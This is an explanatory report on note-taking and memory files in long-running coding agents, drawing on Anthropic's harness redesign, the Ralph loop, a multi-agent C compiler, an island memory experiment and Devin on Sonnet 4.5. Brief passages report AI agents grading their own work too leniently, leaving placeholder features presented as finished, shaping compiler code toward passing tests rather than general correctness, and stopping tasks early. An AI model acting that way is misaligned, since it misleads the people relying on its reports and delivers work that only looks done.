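In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which Prithvi Rajasekaran of its Labs team describes a redesign of the harness. The post discusses context anxiety, Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up work early, which compaction did not cure and the November post did not mention. Rajasekaran (2026) writes that the earlier harness had used Sonnet 4.5 and therefore needed resets. Cognition saw the same behaviour in Devin, its coding agent.

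The resets made the files indispensable, so how much the harness relied on its notes depended partly on a quirk of one model and partly on the size of its context window.

This behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and let each agent work in one continuous session for the whole build, with automatic compaction. In its post on managed agents, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was gone when the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight".

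In the talk, Prabaker instead attributes context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and says it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The two written posts agree, and one is by the developer of the redesigned harness, so Prabaker probably had the wrong model in mind. But none of the three accounts includes measurements of how often a model stopped early, and the problem may be "gone" on one kind of task but not on others. When a listener proposed fixed thresholds for how full the context window should get, neither speaker endorsed them, and Wilson recommended testing the task at hand to choose between fresh sessions and a continuous one.

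Opus 4.5 lost the anxiety about its context window but still had other problems. In November, Anthropic named it as an example of a model that falls short when it has only a loop, compaction and a short request. A model without that anxiety can still start too many features at once or mistake a half-finished application for a finished one.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

The redesign mainly addresses agents' tendency to judge their own work too leniently, a problem the first harness left unsolved. In the November version, the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed. Rajasekaran gave the judging to a second agent and added a third to write the specification, which users previously had to supply.

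The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Its instructions ask for an ambitious scope but only a high-level technical design, because a wrong technical detail at this stage would affect everything built on it. Rajasekaran includes part of one specification, for RetroForge, a program for making 8-bit or 16-bit style video games. It opens with an overview of the product and its intended users. For each feature, it then lists what users should be able to do, such as duplicating a project to start a new game, and what data the program must store. Some of this is fairly specific, including the choice of tile sizes and screen resolutions, but the specification leaves open how to write the code.

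The generator builds the application in "sprints", one feature at a time, and uses git for version control. Before coding starts on each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on a "sprint contract" that defines what counts as done. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. The contracts were detailed; the one for the game maker's third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

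The evaluator then opens the running application with Playwright, another browser automation tool, and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the API and checks the state of the database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a report on what went wrong.

The agents communicate entirely through files. One writes a file, and the other replies in the same file or a new one. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the contracts are in Markdown, the format Anthropic had rejected for the feature list. Markdown is less risky in this design because a second agent reads each version and can object if something has disappeared.

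The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on directly. One criterion was that users can reorder animation frames through the API. The evaluator found that the server read "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error, because the code listed two URL routes in the wrong order. Prabaker says the unit tests had not caught this fault. In another report, the evaluator explained that the rectangle fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the user's drag, although the code already had a working fill function.

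Getting reports like these took several rounds of work. Early versions of the evaluator tested superficially, and they found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the sprint. Rajasekaran read the logs to find where he disagreed with the evaluator's judgement, then rewrote its prompt accordingly. He considers it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

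The team also tried giving the evaluator the full record of the generator's reasoning, but preferred a short, structured handoff file. One reason, according to Prabaker, is that the full record can pass on the generator's mistaken confidence along with the facts.

### The game maker

For the first comparison, Rajasekaran asked both a single agent and the full harness, each using Opus 4.5, to build a 2D retro game maker. The request included a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that move around in such games), character behaviours and a mode for testing the game. A later run used Opus 4.6 and a simpler harness for a different task, building a browser program for composing, recording and mixing music.

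| Run | Model | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | Editors looked usable, but the game did not respond to input |
| Game maker, full harness | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Richer editors and a playable game with some faults |
| Music program, simplified harness | Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | Working arrangement view, mixer and playback; composition still weak |

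The single agent's application seemed fine at first. In play mode, the characters appeared, but the arrow keys and space bar did nothing. This was because the connection between the characters and the code that runs the game was broken, though nothing on the screen indicated the cause.

In the full harness, the planner expanded the same request into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation and an assistant that generates levels from a description. The player could move the character and play, but the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and Rajasekaran got stuck in front of a wall too high to jump over. Like the single agent's version, the program also did not show users that they should create sprites and characters before filling a level.

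The full harness produced the better game because its game worked, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the files. The harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent, ran 18 times as long, and also had a planner, an evaluator, agreed criteria and repeated repairs, which the single agent lacked. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same $200 and tell it to play its own game in a browser before stopping. Even one such test would probably have revealed the main fault, which was that no key worked.

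### Fewer parts with Opus 4.6

Rajasekaran found the full harness bulky, slow and expensive, and tried to simplify it. He first removed a lot at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect on the finished application.

Rajasekaran removed the sprints first. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released during this work, plans more carefully and retrieves information from long contexts better, and it built coherently for more than two hours without having its work divided into single features. The evaluator now checked the whole application after each round of building instead of grading every sprint. Rajasekaran kept the evaluator because the generator still left out details or built placeholders, but he found it unnecessary for tasks the model already handled reliably on its own.

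The redesign also kept the planner. Without it, the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. This is the closest the redesign comes to testing the effect of a file, because removing the planner also removes the specification. But it removes the planning too, so their effects can't be separated. A generator that planned ambitiously without saving the plan might do just as well in a continuous session, or it might lose much of the plan at the first compaction.

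The costs of the music program show where the work went:

| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. They led to two more rounds of building, which cost $42.77, so roughly $53 of the $125 went on finding and repairing what the first build had missed. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but listed central functions that existed only for show: users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it noted, among other gaps, that the record button switched on and off without recording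 any sound. Without the reports, the generator would presumably have stopped after the first build, leaving a program that looked finished and had cost just under $72.

The run also had a limitation that better reports could not fix, because Claude can't hear. The evaluator could confirm that there was a melody but not judge whether it was any good. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson said the music was poor.

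This run cost $125, compared with $200 for the game maker, but the two runs used different models to build different applications, so the saving can't be attributed to the simpler harness.

### The files that stayed

Resets and sprints disappeared within a few months, while most of the files survived in some form.

| File | Written by | Purpose | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Planner | Fixes the scope of the product | Kept |
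| Definition of done | Generator and evaluator | States how to test each piece of work before the coding starts | Kept in some form, without the sprints |
| Evaluation report | Evaluator | Tells the generator what to repair | Kept, but after each round of building |
| Work log | Any of the agents | Records attempts, bugs and fixes | Kept, mainly for later work on the product |

The role of the contracts is the least clear. They belonged to the sprints, and the cost table for the music program doesn't list contract negotiation separately. The first report on that program compared it with the specification, which explicitly required the missing functions. But Prabaker and Wilson still describe the generator and evaluator as negotiating features, tests and contracts, while the harness regularly puts the original specification back into both agents' sessions for reference.

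The specification and the reports probably outlasted the resets because they pass information between agents that have separate context windows. `claude-progress.txt` made up for memory that the harness itself erased, and a model that can keep working in one session needs this less. A larger window for the generator doesn't give it the evaluator's findings, so the agents still need some kind of message, and a file also survives compaction. A developer could deliver the same text as an ordinary message instead, so the exchange matters more than the file format or storage on disk.

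Some of the progress log's readers are different in the newer harness. The prompts ask the agents to record what they learn in JSON throughout the work. The log's timestamped entries record what an agent tried, what bug the evaluator found, what fix followed and whether it worked. A second document describes the project and its folders. Prabaker uses both when he returns to a finished application and continues with Claude Code, and says they are enough for that. He describes no comparison with starting from the code and git history alone. The agents write these notes, too, because the prompts ask for them.

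### How much of the result is due to the notes

Anthropic has not published a test that removes only the progress file. The November harness introduced fresh sessions, the feature list, the log, the start-up script, the limit of one feature and browser tests together. Anthropic described what improved but published no scores for the harness as a whole or for any part of it. It calls the limit of one feature critical and the improvement from browser testing dramatic. Other researchers have run experiments that isolate stored state, but on smaller tasks.

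The March results rest on very few runs. Rajasekaran reports one pair of runs for the game maker and a single run for the music program, with no run without the harness for comparison. He assessed the applications himself, knowing which harness had built each one, and had tuned the evaluator to agree with his own judgement. That's reasonable for an engineer who wants to improve a tool. Obvious failures, such as a game ignoring the keyboard, can be identified without careful statistics, but smaller differences, such as whether an interface feels polished, are much less certain. Prabaker also warns that the team's quality scores are not very comparable across products and runs.

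The wording of the prompts may also account for some of the improvement that appears to come from the exchange of files. In earlier experiments on website design, Rajasekaran gave the grading criteria to both the generator and the evaluator. The first design was noticeably better than one made without any such prompt, even before the evaluator gave any feedback. The criteria for the applications could have had a similar effect by telling the generator in advance what good work looks like.

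For these reasons, the case is better evidence for the feature list and the evaluator's reports than for the progress log. The list and the reports each address a failure that the developers saw repeatedly, and the reports demonstrably led to repairs. The argument for the log is mostly that a session without memory needs some account of earlier work. This is hard to dispute when the harness resets the context every few minutes, but the argument is weaker when the code, the git history and the feature list are available, and weaker still when the session never ends.

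Anthropic's post on managed agents concludes from the abandoned resets that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions can become outdated as models improve. The post makes this point about harnesses as a whole, but it also applies to rules about notes. A prompt that requires a summary every ten minutes may have made sense for Sonnet 4.5 but may only use up tokens with a later model. Developers have to remove the rule to find out, as Rajasekaran did with the sprints.

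Anthropic responded by building a hosted service that avoids some of these choices. The service saves every event of a run in a log outside the context window. The harness can later fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before an error, and if the harness crashes, a new one can continue from the last event. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) lists durable sessions like these, independent verification, and repairable memory as requirements for long-running agents.

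An automatic log can do one of the jobs of `claude-progress.txt`, because it records what happened even if a session ends before the agent writes its summary. But it would be far too long to read at the start of each session. In the invented example above, session 13 needed one sentence about a flickering sidebar, which in a complete log would be among hundreds of commands and test results. The agent in session 12 could pick it out for a note on what it had tried, but would have to guess what will matter later. The agent in session 13 would know what it needs, but might not think to search the log for it.

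## Agents restarted again and again: a C compiler and an hourly reset

Anthropic's harness for web applications gave the first session its own prompt and later divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. A much cruder design uses neither feature. A short script starts the agent with a fixed prompt, waits for it to stop, and restarts it with the same prompt and an empty context window, so only files carry over.

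### The Ralph loop

Developers call this design the Ralph loop, after Ralph Wiggum, the naive and eager boy in *The Simpsons*. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gave it the name and reduced it to one line of shell script:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Future AGI, a software vendor, dates Huntley's post to 14 July 2025. Huntley was using the loop to build a new programming language called CURSED. `PROMPT.md` contains the prompt, and a few other files carry information from one iteration to the next. The agent writes the specifications in `specs/` at the start, after a long conversation with the developer. `fix_plan.md` is a prioritized to-do list. `AGENT.md` explains how to compile and run the project, and the agent has to correct it whenever it needs several attempts to find the right command. The prompt also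 forbids, in capital letters, putting status reports in `AGENT.md`, presumably because the agent kept adding them.

Every iteration reloads the plan and the specifications, and the agent picks the item it considers most important. Huntley admits this wastes tokens, but he finds that results get worse as the context window fills up, so he insists on one item per iteration, at least early on. In the prompt he published, he asks for ten items, so he had evidently relaxed the rule by then.

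The plan is disposable, unlike the feature list in Anthropic's harness. The agent removes items once they are done, and Huntley has deleted the whole file several times, when the agent ran out of tasks or went off track. He then runs the loop with a different prompt to have up to 500 subagents (helpers with their own context windows) compare the code with the specifications and write a new list. He warns them in the prompt that the existing plan may be incorrect. He can delete the plan because most of it can be worked out again from the code and the specifications, but he loses the findings about bugs that the agent also has to record there.

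An error in the specifications does more damage than one in the plan. Huntley noticed only after a month that one specification defined the same keyword for two conflicting purposes, and a lot of work had gone to waste by then. Deleting the plan would not have helped, since the new one would have come from the same specification.

He also asks for notes inside the tests that explain why each test matters. In his experience, these notes help a later session decide whether to repair, change or delete a failing test. An agent working on the test will see the note without searching for it.

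Other developers have since used similar files. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, lists `prd.json` for the plan, `progress.txt` for working notes and `AGENTS.md` for rules. *Ralph*, a tool on GitHub, keeps its memory in `prd.json`, `progress.txt` and the git history. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, adds a way to stop the loop, which ends when Claude outputs an agreed phrase or reaches a set number of iterations. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that one engineer, Max Kanat-Alexander, thinks the loop may have been a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt.

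Huntley offers no measurements. He watched the runs and adjusted the prompt whenever the agent went wrong. He warns that developers will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile. He expects the loop to get a new project about 90% finished, but he wouldn't use it on an existing one.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

The best-documented project built with this kind of loop is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in Rust over two weeks, from scratch and without internet access. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) dates the post to 5 February 2026.

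| Measure | Total | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | – |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $10 |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | About 1 million |
| Output tokens | 140 million | About 70,000 |
| Finished code | 100,000 lines | About 50 lines |

Dividing the totals by the number of sessions gives an average of about 50 lines of the final product and 70,000 tokens of output per session. Most of the output must therefore have been reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

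The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also compiles the game Doom and the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini had tested earlier models on the same project, and one of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

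Carlini prompted Claude to break the problem into small pieces, track its current work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. He also told the agents to maintain extensive READMEs (files that explain a project to newcomers) and progress files, and to update them often. Each session began in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment), and an agent with no context can spend a lot of time getting oriented in a large project.

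These are standing instructions, but Claude went a little beyond them. When it was stuck on a bug, it often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Carlini presents this as the agents' own decision. But they had already been told to track their work and write progress files, so it isn't evidence of unprompted note-taking in the way that the notes Devin kept when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be.

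The agents also left design documents for all the major subsystems, which Chris Lattner (2026) found impressive when he reviewed the published repository in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and recognised much of its design in the new compiler. He thinks LLVM and GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, were clearly in Claude's training data. So the design documents, like some of the Pokémon notes, may contain knowledge the model already had, and a later session might have been able to reconstruct much of it without them.

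### Files that divide the work

With 16 agents on one project, two of them can easily start on the same problem. Carlini had no central agent to assign tasks. The agents instead claimed them through files in a shared git repository:

1. An agent writes a small text file in the folder `current_tasks/`, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`. This file is its lock on the task.
2. If two agents claim the same task, git's synchronisation exposes the clash, and the second agent has to pick something else.
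3. The agent works in its own copy of the code, then pulls the other agents' changes, merges them with its own and pushes the result to the shared repository.
4. It removes the lock, and the loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

A lock file is an unusual kind of note because its main readers are other agents working at the same time. They can learn nearly all they need from its name, and it is useful only while it is current. If an agent crashes before removing its lock, the task looks taken although no agent is working on it.

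Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had many coordination problems that Carlini doesn't mention. In its first design, agents with equal status coordinated through one shared file. They held locks for too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without taking a lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. According to Cursor, more prompting didn't help.

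One likely reason for the difference is that Cursor's agents all needed the same file, whereas Carlini's had one file per task and conflicted only when they tried to take the same task. The companies may also have used different models, and neither compared the two arrangements directly.

Carlini's locks failed when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could take a different test from hundreds of independent ones or, later, a different small open-source program. The kernel was a single huge task that nobody had yet broken into parts, so the agents could not use the text-file locks to divide it. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, the 16 agents were no more useful than one.

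Carlini solved this with a new test harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the harness could narrow the search by switching some of those files to GCC. For example, if one of 64 files is at fault, halving the number of candidates each time finds it in six builds. Because the selection was random, different agents got different bugs and could work in parallel again. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further technique.

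### Tests and notes in the compiler project

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, so that Claude could orient itself without him. For a new session, a failing test serves some of the purposes of a progress file. It gives the agent something to work on and shows when the work is finished, and it cannot become outdated the way a hand-written status report can.

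The test results also served as automatic notes. Carlini had the harness print only a few lines and save the details to log files. Each error was logged with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that an agent could find it with a text search. The harness also calculated summary statistics in advance. Because Claude could not track time and would run tests for hours, a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, which made new faults easy to spot.

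There is better evidence for the tests than for the notes. The GCC comparison helped the agents make progress again on a task where all 16 had been stuck, even though they presumably already had the progress files. Carlini describes no similar improvement from changing the instructions about notes. The progress files plausibly helped, but as with Anthropic's web harness, this is untested because he did not compare runs with and without them. If the files reduced the average session's input by a tenth, they saved more than 200 million tokens over the project.

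Neither the notes nor the tests gave the agents a reliable overview of the whole program. One agent had the job of merging duplicate code, because the others often wrote functions that already existed. Huntley reports the same problem, which arises when an agent's search misses existing code and the agent concludes that it isn't there. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added automatic checks on every change, but the problem still occurred when he tried to remove the last limitations.

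The compiler still had several limitations. Its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Its own assembler and linker, the tools for the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy. Linux needs some 16-bit code to start on x86 processors, and that code must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler called GCC for this step.

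Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of making the compiler general, and he expects it to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suites. Better notes might well have made this worse, because an agent that starts a session by reading which tests pass is likely to focus on those same tests.

### Thirty hours on an island

In the compiler project, the code carried most of the results from one session to the next. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied agents that kept almost nothing between sessions except their own files. The MIT researchers connected coding assistants to a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives text descriptions and sends commands to walk, jump, pick up, place or throw. It has no assigned task. The first message is "Begin", and the system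 prompt describes the agent as curious and easily bored.

The main experiment ran 13 copies of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each. Five agents using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 also ran for 30 hours each, and the team tested two smaller Claude models for ten hours each. The Opus agents built towers, climbed, arranged the cubes into pictures and tested the island's physics. The agents wrote Python scripts to control their movements, but the task wasn't software development.

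Cloos and colleagues found that compaction was not enough, because after a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into idling loops. They therefore reset the agent every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the harness warned the agent and told it to update its memory files. The reset also returned the island to its original state, which removed the towers but kept the notes and scripts.

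The researchers say the resets helped, but their description of the method gives no figures on idling with and without them. The finding seems to contradict Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which worked well without resets. The difference may be due to the agent on the island having no task. A model that builds an application always has another feature to add or bug to fix, whereas the agent on the island kept ending its turn and receiving an automatic request to continue. Some agents replied to several of these requests with only a full stop. After enough such exchanges, the history may make similar replies more likely, and a summary could preserve the pattern where a reset removes it. But some agents spent time resting even with the hourly resets.

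### What the island agents wrote down

The researchers gave the agents two memory files with detailed instructions. The episodic file is a diary. Each entry has a time, a one-sentence summary and a short paragraph of detail, and the agent may never change or delete an entry. The semantic file holds knowledge and techniques, sorted by topic. There, the agent should mark claims as verified or as hypotheses, leave out dates, and rewrite a belief as soon as it turns out to be wrong. Each new session starts with the whole semantic file but only the summaries from the diary.

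One agent's semantic file included a ten-step route to the top of the Spire (the tallest platform) and a table of how high a block flies at different throwing speeds. It also explained how to "wear" the ring by placing it at the starting point and stepping off the edge of the island to reappear inside the hole.

Both files grew at a roughly constant rate over the 30 hours, and agents rarely deleted anything, although the system prompt told them to revise their files periodically. The diary was supposed to grow this way, but growth is more of a problem for the semantic file because every session has to read all of it. File size doesn't show how often agents rewrote entries, though, so the semantic file could still contain many corrections.

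The Codex agents' files grew more slowly, and their notes recorded a narrower range of activities. Counting activities from notes makes an agent that writes less appear to do less, but a separate analysis of the session transcripts confirmed that the Codex agents spent more time resting or editing files.

Five more Claude agents ran with only a minimal system prompt and no character description, and their range of activities was not clearly different. They still had both memory files with all the instructions in them, so this comparison can't show whether they would have kept notes without being asked.

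### The same agents with and without their notes

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each of the 13 Opus agents four goals, with one hour for each goal on a fresh island. They compared these agents with 13 others that had the same model and harness but blank memory files.

| Goal | With 30 hours of notes | With blank memory files |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
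| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and every agent managed more than 4 |

This is much stronger evidence for notes than the compiler project provides, because the two groups differ only in the content of their memory files. Each group has only 13 agents, but if the notes made no difference to the first goal, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. The island is also invented, so the model can't have learned its peculiarities in training, as it may have with Pokémon.

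The notes helped with the first goal. Twelve cubes are enough for two towers. A third needs more cubes, which appear when the rock hits something hard enough. Almost all the experienced agents had recorded this. One agent with blank files built two towers and declared the goal met because it thought two was the maximum. It kept exploring, noticed an extra block near the rock, worked out where it had come from, and went on to complete five towers. So an agent without notes could learn this within the hour, but having the notes made that unnecessary.

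The researchers then erased single pieces of knowledge from three agents' files and ran each version five times per goal. Without the entries on making new cubes, one agent averaged two towers instead of six, while its other results stayed the same. Another agent had found that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known their own simulator allowed. With that knowledge erased, it needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable. A correct note can still lead an agent to choose the wrong method for a particular goal.

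The third piece of knowledge was a false belief that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that the agent should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted it, the agent built significantly taller towers. They chose these three agents because their files contained something worth testing, so the results show that a single entry can matter a great deal, but not how much a typical entry matters.

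### Format, timing and old notes

The three projects gave the agents different amounts of freedom:

| | Ralph loop for CURSED | C compiler | Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Huntley assigns each file a purpose | Mostly up to the agents, apart from the lock files | Researchers set the fields, labels and rules |
| Time of writing | After a discovery, a passed test or a finished turn | Often, and at the start and end of each task | During the session, and five minutes before each reset |
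| Old notes | Agent clears finished items; Huntley sometimes deletes the plan | Agents remove locks and update progress files | Diary is permanent; agent should correct the semantic file |

No controlled comparison has tested these differences, but some follow from how a session ends. In the two loops, the agent normally ends its own session and can finish its notes first. On the island, a session ends at a fixed time whatever the agent is doing, so the agent needs a warning. But a note written in the last five minutes may record a conclusion the agent has not had time to test.

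The strict format didn't keep false claims out either. One island agent recorded under the label "verified" that jumping lifts it about two centimetres and is useless for climbing. It added that climbing was a dead end not worth more time. It never reached a raised platform in 30 hours, though the other twelve agents all learned to do so by combining a jump with a walking command.

Other agents did correct their mistakes. One had noted as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from higher up and went on to use the rock as a step to the Spire. Another recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles. When it later tried fifty cycles, its program reported success after 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent realised that it had been catching the blocks again just after letting go, and cancelled the record. But it was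 not allowed to change old diary entries, so unless it broke this rule, the summary of its false success would still appear at the start of every session.

Huntley's method of deleting the list and having the agent write a new one works for a plan, because the agent can derive it again from the code and specifications. It would work badly for the island's semantic file, because the agent would have to repeat hours of experiments. It would be faster for each session to retest one or two old claims, starting with warnings against trying something. If such a warning is wrong, an agent that follows it won't see a failure that reveals the mistake. For the agent that had given up on jumping, a single test would have taken a few seconds.

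## Devin on Claude Sonnet 4.5: notes nobody asked for

The agents in the compiler project, on the island and in Anthropic's web harness were prompted to keep notes. In September 2025, Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept notes in Devin, Cognition's coding agent, without being prompted to. Devin already had its own memory system, so Cognition could try relying on the model's notes instead.

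### What Cognition saw

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) explains why the company rebuilt Devin for the new model instead of swapping it in. One reason was that Sonnet 4.5 used the file system as its memory. It often wrote, or tried to write, summaries and notes in files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md. Cognition thought these notes were partly for the user and partly for the model's later reference, and inferred that Anthropic had trained the model to save its state in files.

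The model didn't put its notes in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where developers write standing instructions for coding agents. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, so a model planning carefully for a later session there would have had a reason to choose it over SUMMARY.md, which the model might never open in that session. But Devin is a different harness, and the model may have left CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md alone because they belong to the developer.

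Sonnet 4.5 took more notes as it neared the end of its context window. It was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own window. This awareness also produced the context anxiety that Anthropic addressed with resets in its web harness. The model cut tasks short even when it had plenty of room left, and it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

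Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop the model from finishing early. It then found that it worked well to turn on the model's one-million-token context window but let Devin use only 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally, as if it had plenty of room.

Cognition doesn't say whether the trick also reduced the number of notes. That result would have been informative, because the trick changed the model's estimate of its context space but not the space it could use. Cognition also says the model writes more summary tokens "the shorter the context window", but it's unclear whether this means a window with little room left or one with little in it so far.

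The claim that nobody asked for the notes also depends on Cognition's word, since its post doesn't include Devin's system prompt. A prompt can encourage summaries indirectly, for example by asking the agent to keep the user informed. But Cognition wrote the prompt and was surprised by the notes, so it probably hadn't asked for them in any obvious way.

### Relying on the notes instead of Devin's memory

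Cognition hoped the model's notes could replace some of Devin's memory management. When Cognition turned off Devin's compaction and summarisation systems, performance fell. The model's notes were not complete enough, so it lacked specific knowledge it needed. Sometimes it had paraphrased the task and left out important details. Cognition's explanation is that the model "didn't know what it didn't know", or what it might need later.

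Leaving part of the task out of the notes is especially damaging because a later session can't recover the user's request from the code. A harness can easily prevent this by saving the original request and putting it at the top of every new context window, as Anthropic's redesigned harness does with the specification. The notes then only have to record what happened afterwards.

In another test, Cognition explicitly told the agent to use the state it had saved earlier. This sometimes helped, but it was less effective than Devin's existing memory systems. Cognition also saw runs in which the agent spent more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem.

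These observations don't show that the notes were worse than nothing, because Cognition compared them with a memory system its engineers had built for this purpose, which should beat notes the model writes on its own initiative. To show whether the notes had any value, Cognition would need to compare Devin with the notes alone to Devin with neither the notes nor the memory system, and it doesn't report that comparison.

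The post also gives no figures for these effects. Cognition reports that the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast, planned 18% better and scored 12% higher on its evaluations, but those numbers combine the new model with all the changes to the harness. Cognition also sells Devin, so it has an interest in finding its own memory system worthwhile. However, the failures it describes are specific enough to be believable, and it had hoped for the opposite result.

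Cognition thought it very likely that prompting could improve the notes, and only warned developers not to expect "a perfect system for free". That seems right for some of the omissions. Developers can prompt the model to copy the user's request word for word or list every failed approach, but they can't specify which detail of a database schema will matter three hours later.

When the harness already keeps what the agent needs, even a good note may not be worth writing. In the calculation at the start, D, the effort of rediscovering the content, drops to nearly zero, but the agent still spends effort writing the note and more each time it reads it.

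### Products that ask for notes

When a model has Anthropic's memory tool, it has always been prompted to keep notes. Whenever a developer includes the tool, Anthropic adds the "memory protocol" described earlier, a standing instruction to read and update notes. The protocol's last part begins "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and warns that Claude risks losing any progress it hasn't recorded.

The warning applies to every request, so even in a five-minute task that will never fill the context window, it may lead the model to write notes nobody will read. The protocol also includes very little guidance on what a good note contains, so it wouldn't prevent the omissions Cognition found. For cluttered directories, Anthropic suggests an extra prompt that asks Claude to keep its files up to date and create new ones only when necessary.

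The memory tool was still in beta in November 2025, but it already supported Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic was already adding an instruction automatically. An outside observer could therefore easily mistake notes prompted by that instruction for spontaneous ones. That probably didn't happen at Cognition, because the memory tool keeps its files in a `/memories` directory, while Cognition describes ordinary files with names typical of a software project.

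Claude Code also has an automatic memory. MemoryPlugin's *Claude Code Memory, Explained*, from a company that sells a competing product, dates its release to version 2.1.59 in February 2026. It is on by default in local sessions. Claude keeps an index called MEMORY.md for each project, along with separate files for individual topics. According to Anthropic, it saves four kinds of information:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences
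- corrections the user made and approaches the user confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and git history don't show
- where to find information outside the project, such as a list of open bugs

Claude decides during the work whether anything is worth saving, and in many sessions it saves nothing. At the start of a session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. If Claude makes the index too long, the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the file. The harness also records when Claude last changed each memory, which helps a later session judge whether it may be out of date.

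Anthropic seems to have narrowed what Claude saves since the memory feature launched. The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks* reported then that the feature recorded debugging patterns so users wouldn't have to explain a fix twice. The current documentation says that Claude skips debugging fixes, architecture and file paths because it can work them out from the code. The same rule would exclude most of a SUMMARY.md that only retells the last hour of work.

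Claude chooses what to write in these memories, but the harness provides the directory, the categories and the exclusions. This level of prompting is closest to a standing instruction, so a full MEMORY.md is weak evidence that the model would take notes in an empty folder without being prompted.

### Guidance on extra files

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that recent Claude models sometimes create files nobody requested, especially Python scripts, as a temporary scratchpad before they produce the final output, and that this can improve results in coding. Developers who don't want the files can tell Claude to remove them at the end. The guide also warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer, partly by creating extra files.

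Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5, running in Devin, often wrote short scripts and tests to check its work, which generally made long tasks more reliable. But when two local servers had a port conflict, it wrote an elaborate script to work around it instead of stopping one of the servers.

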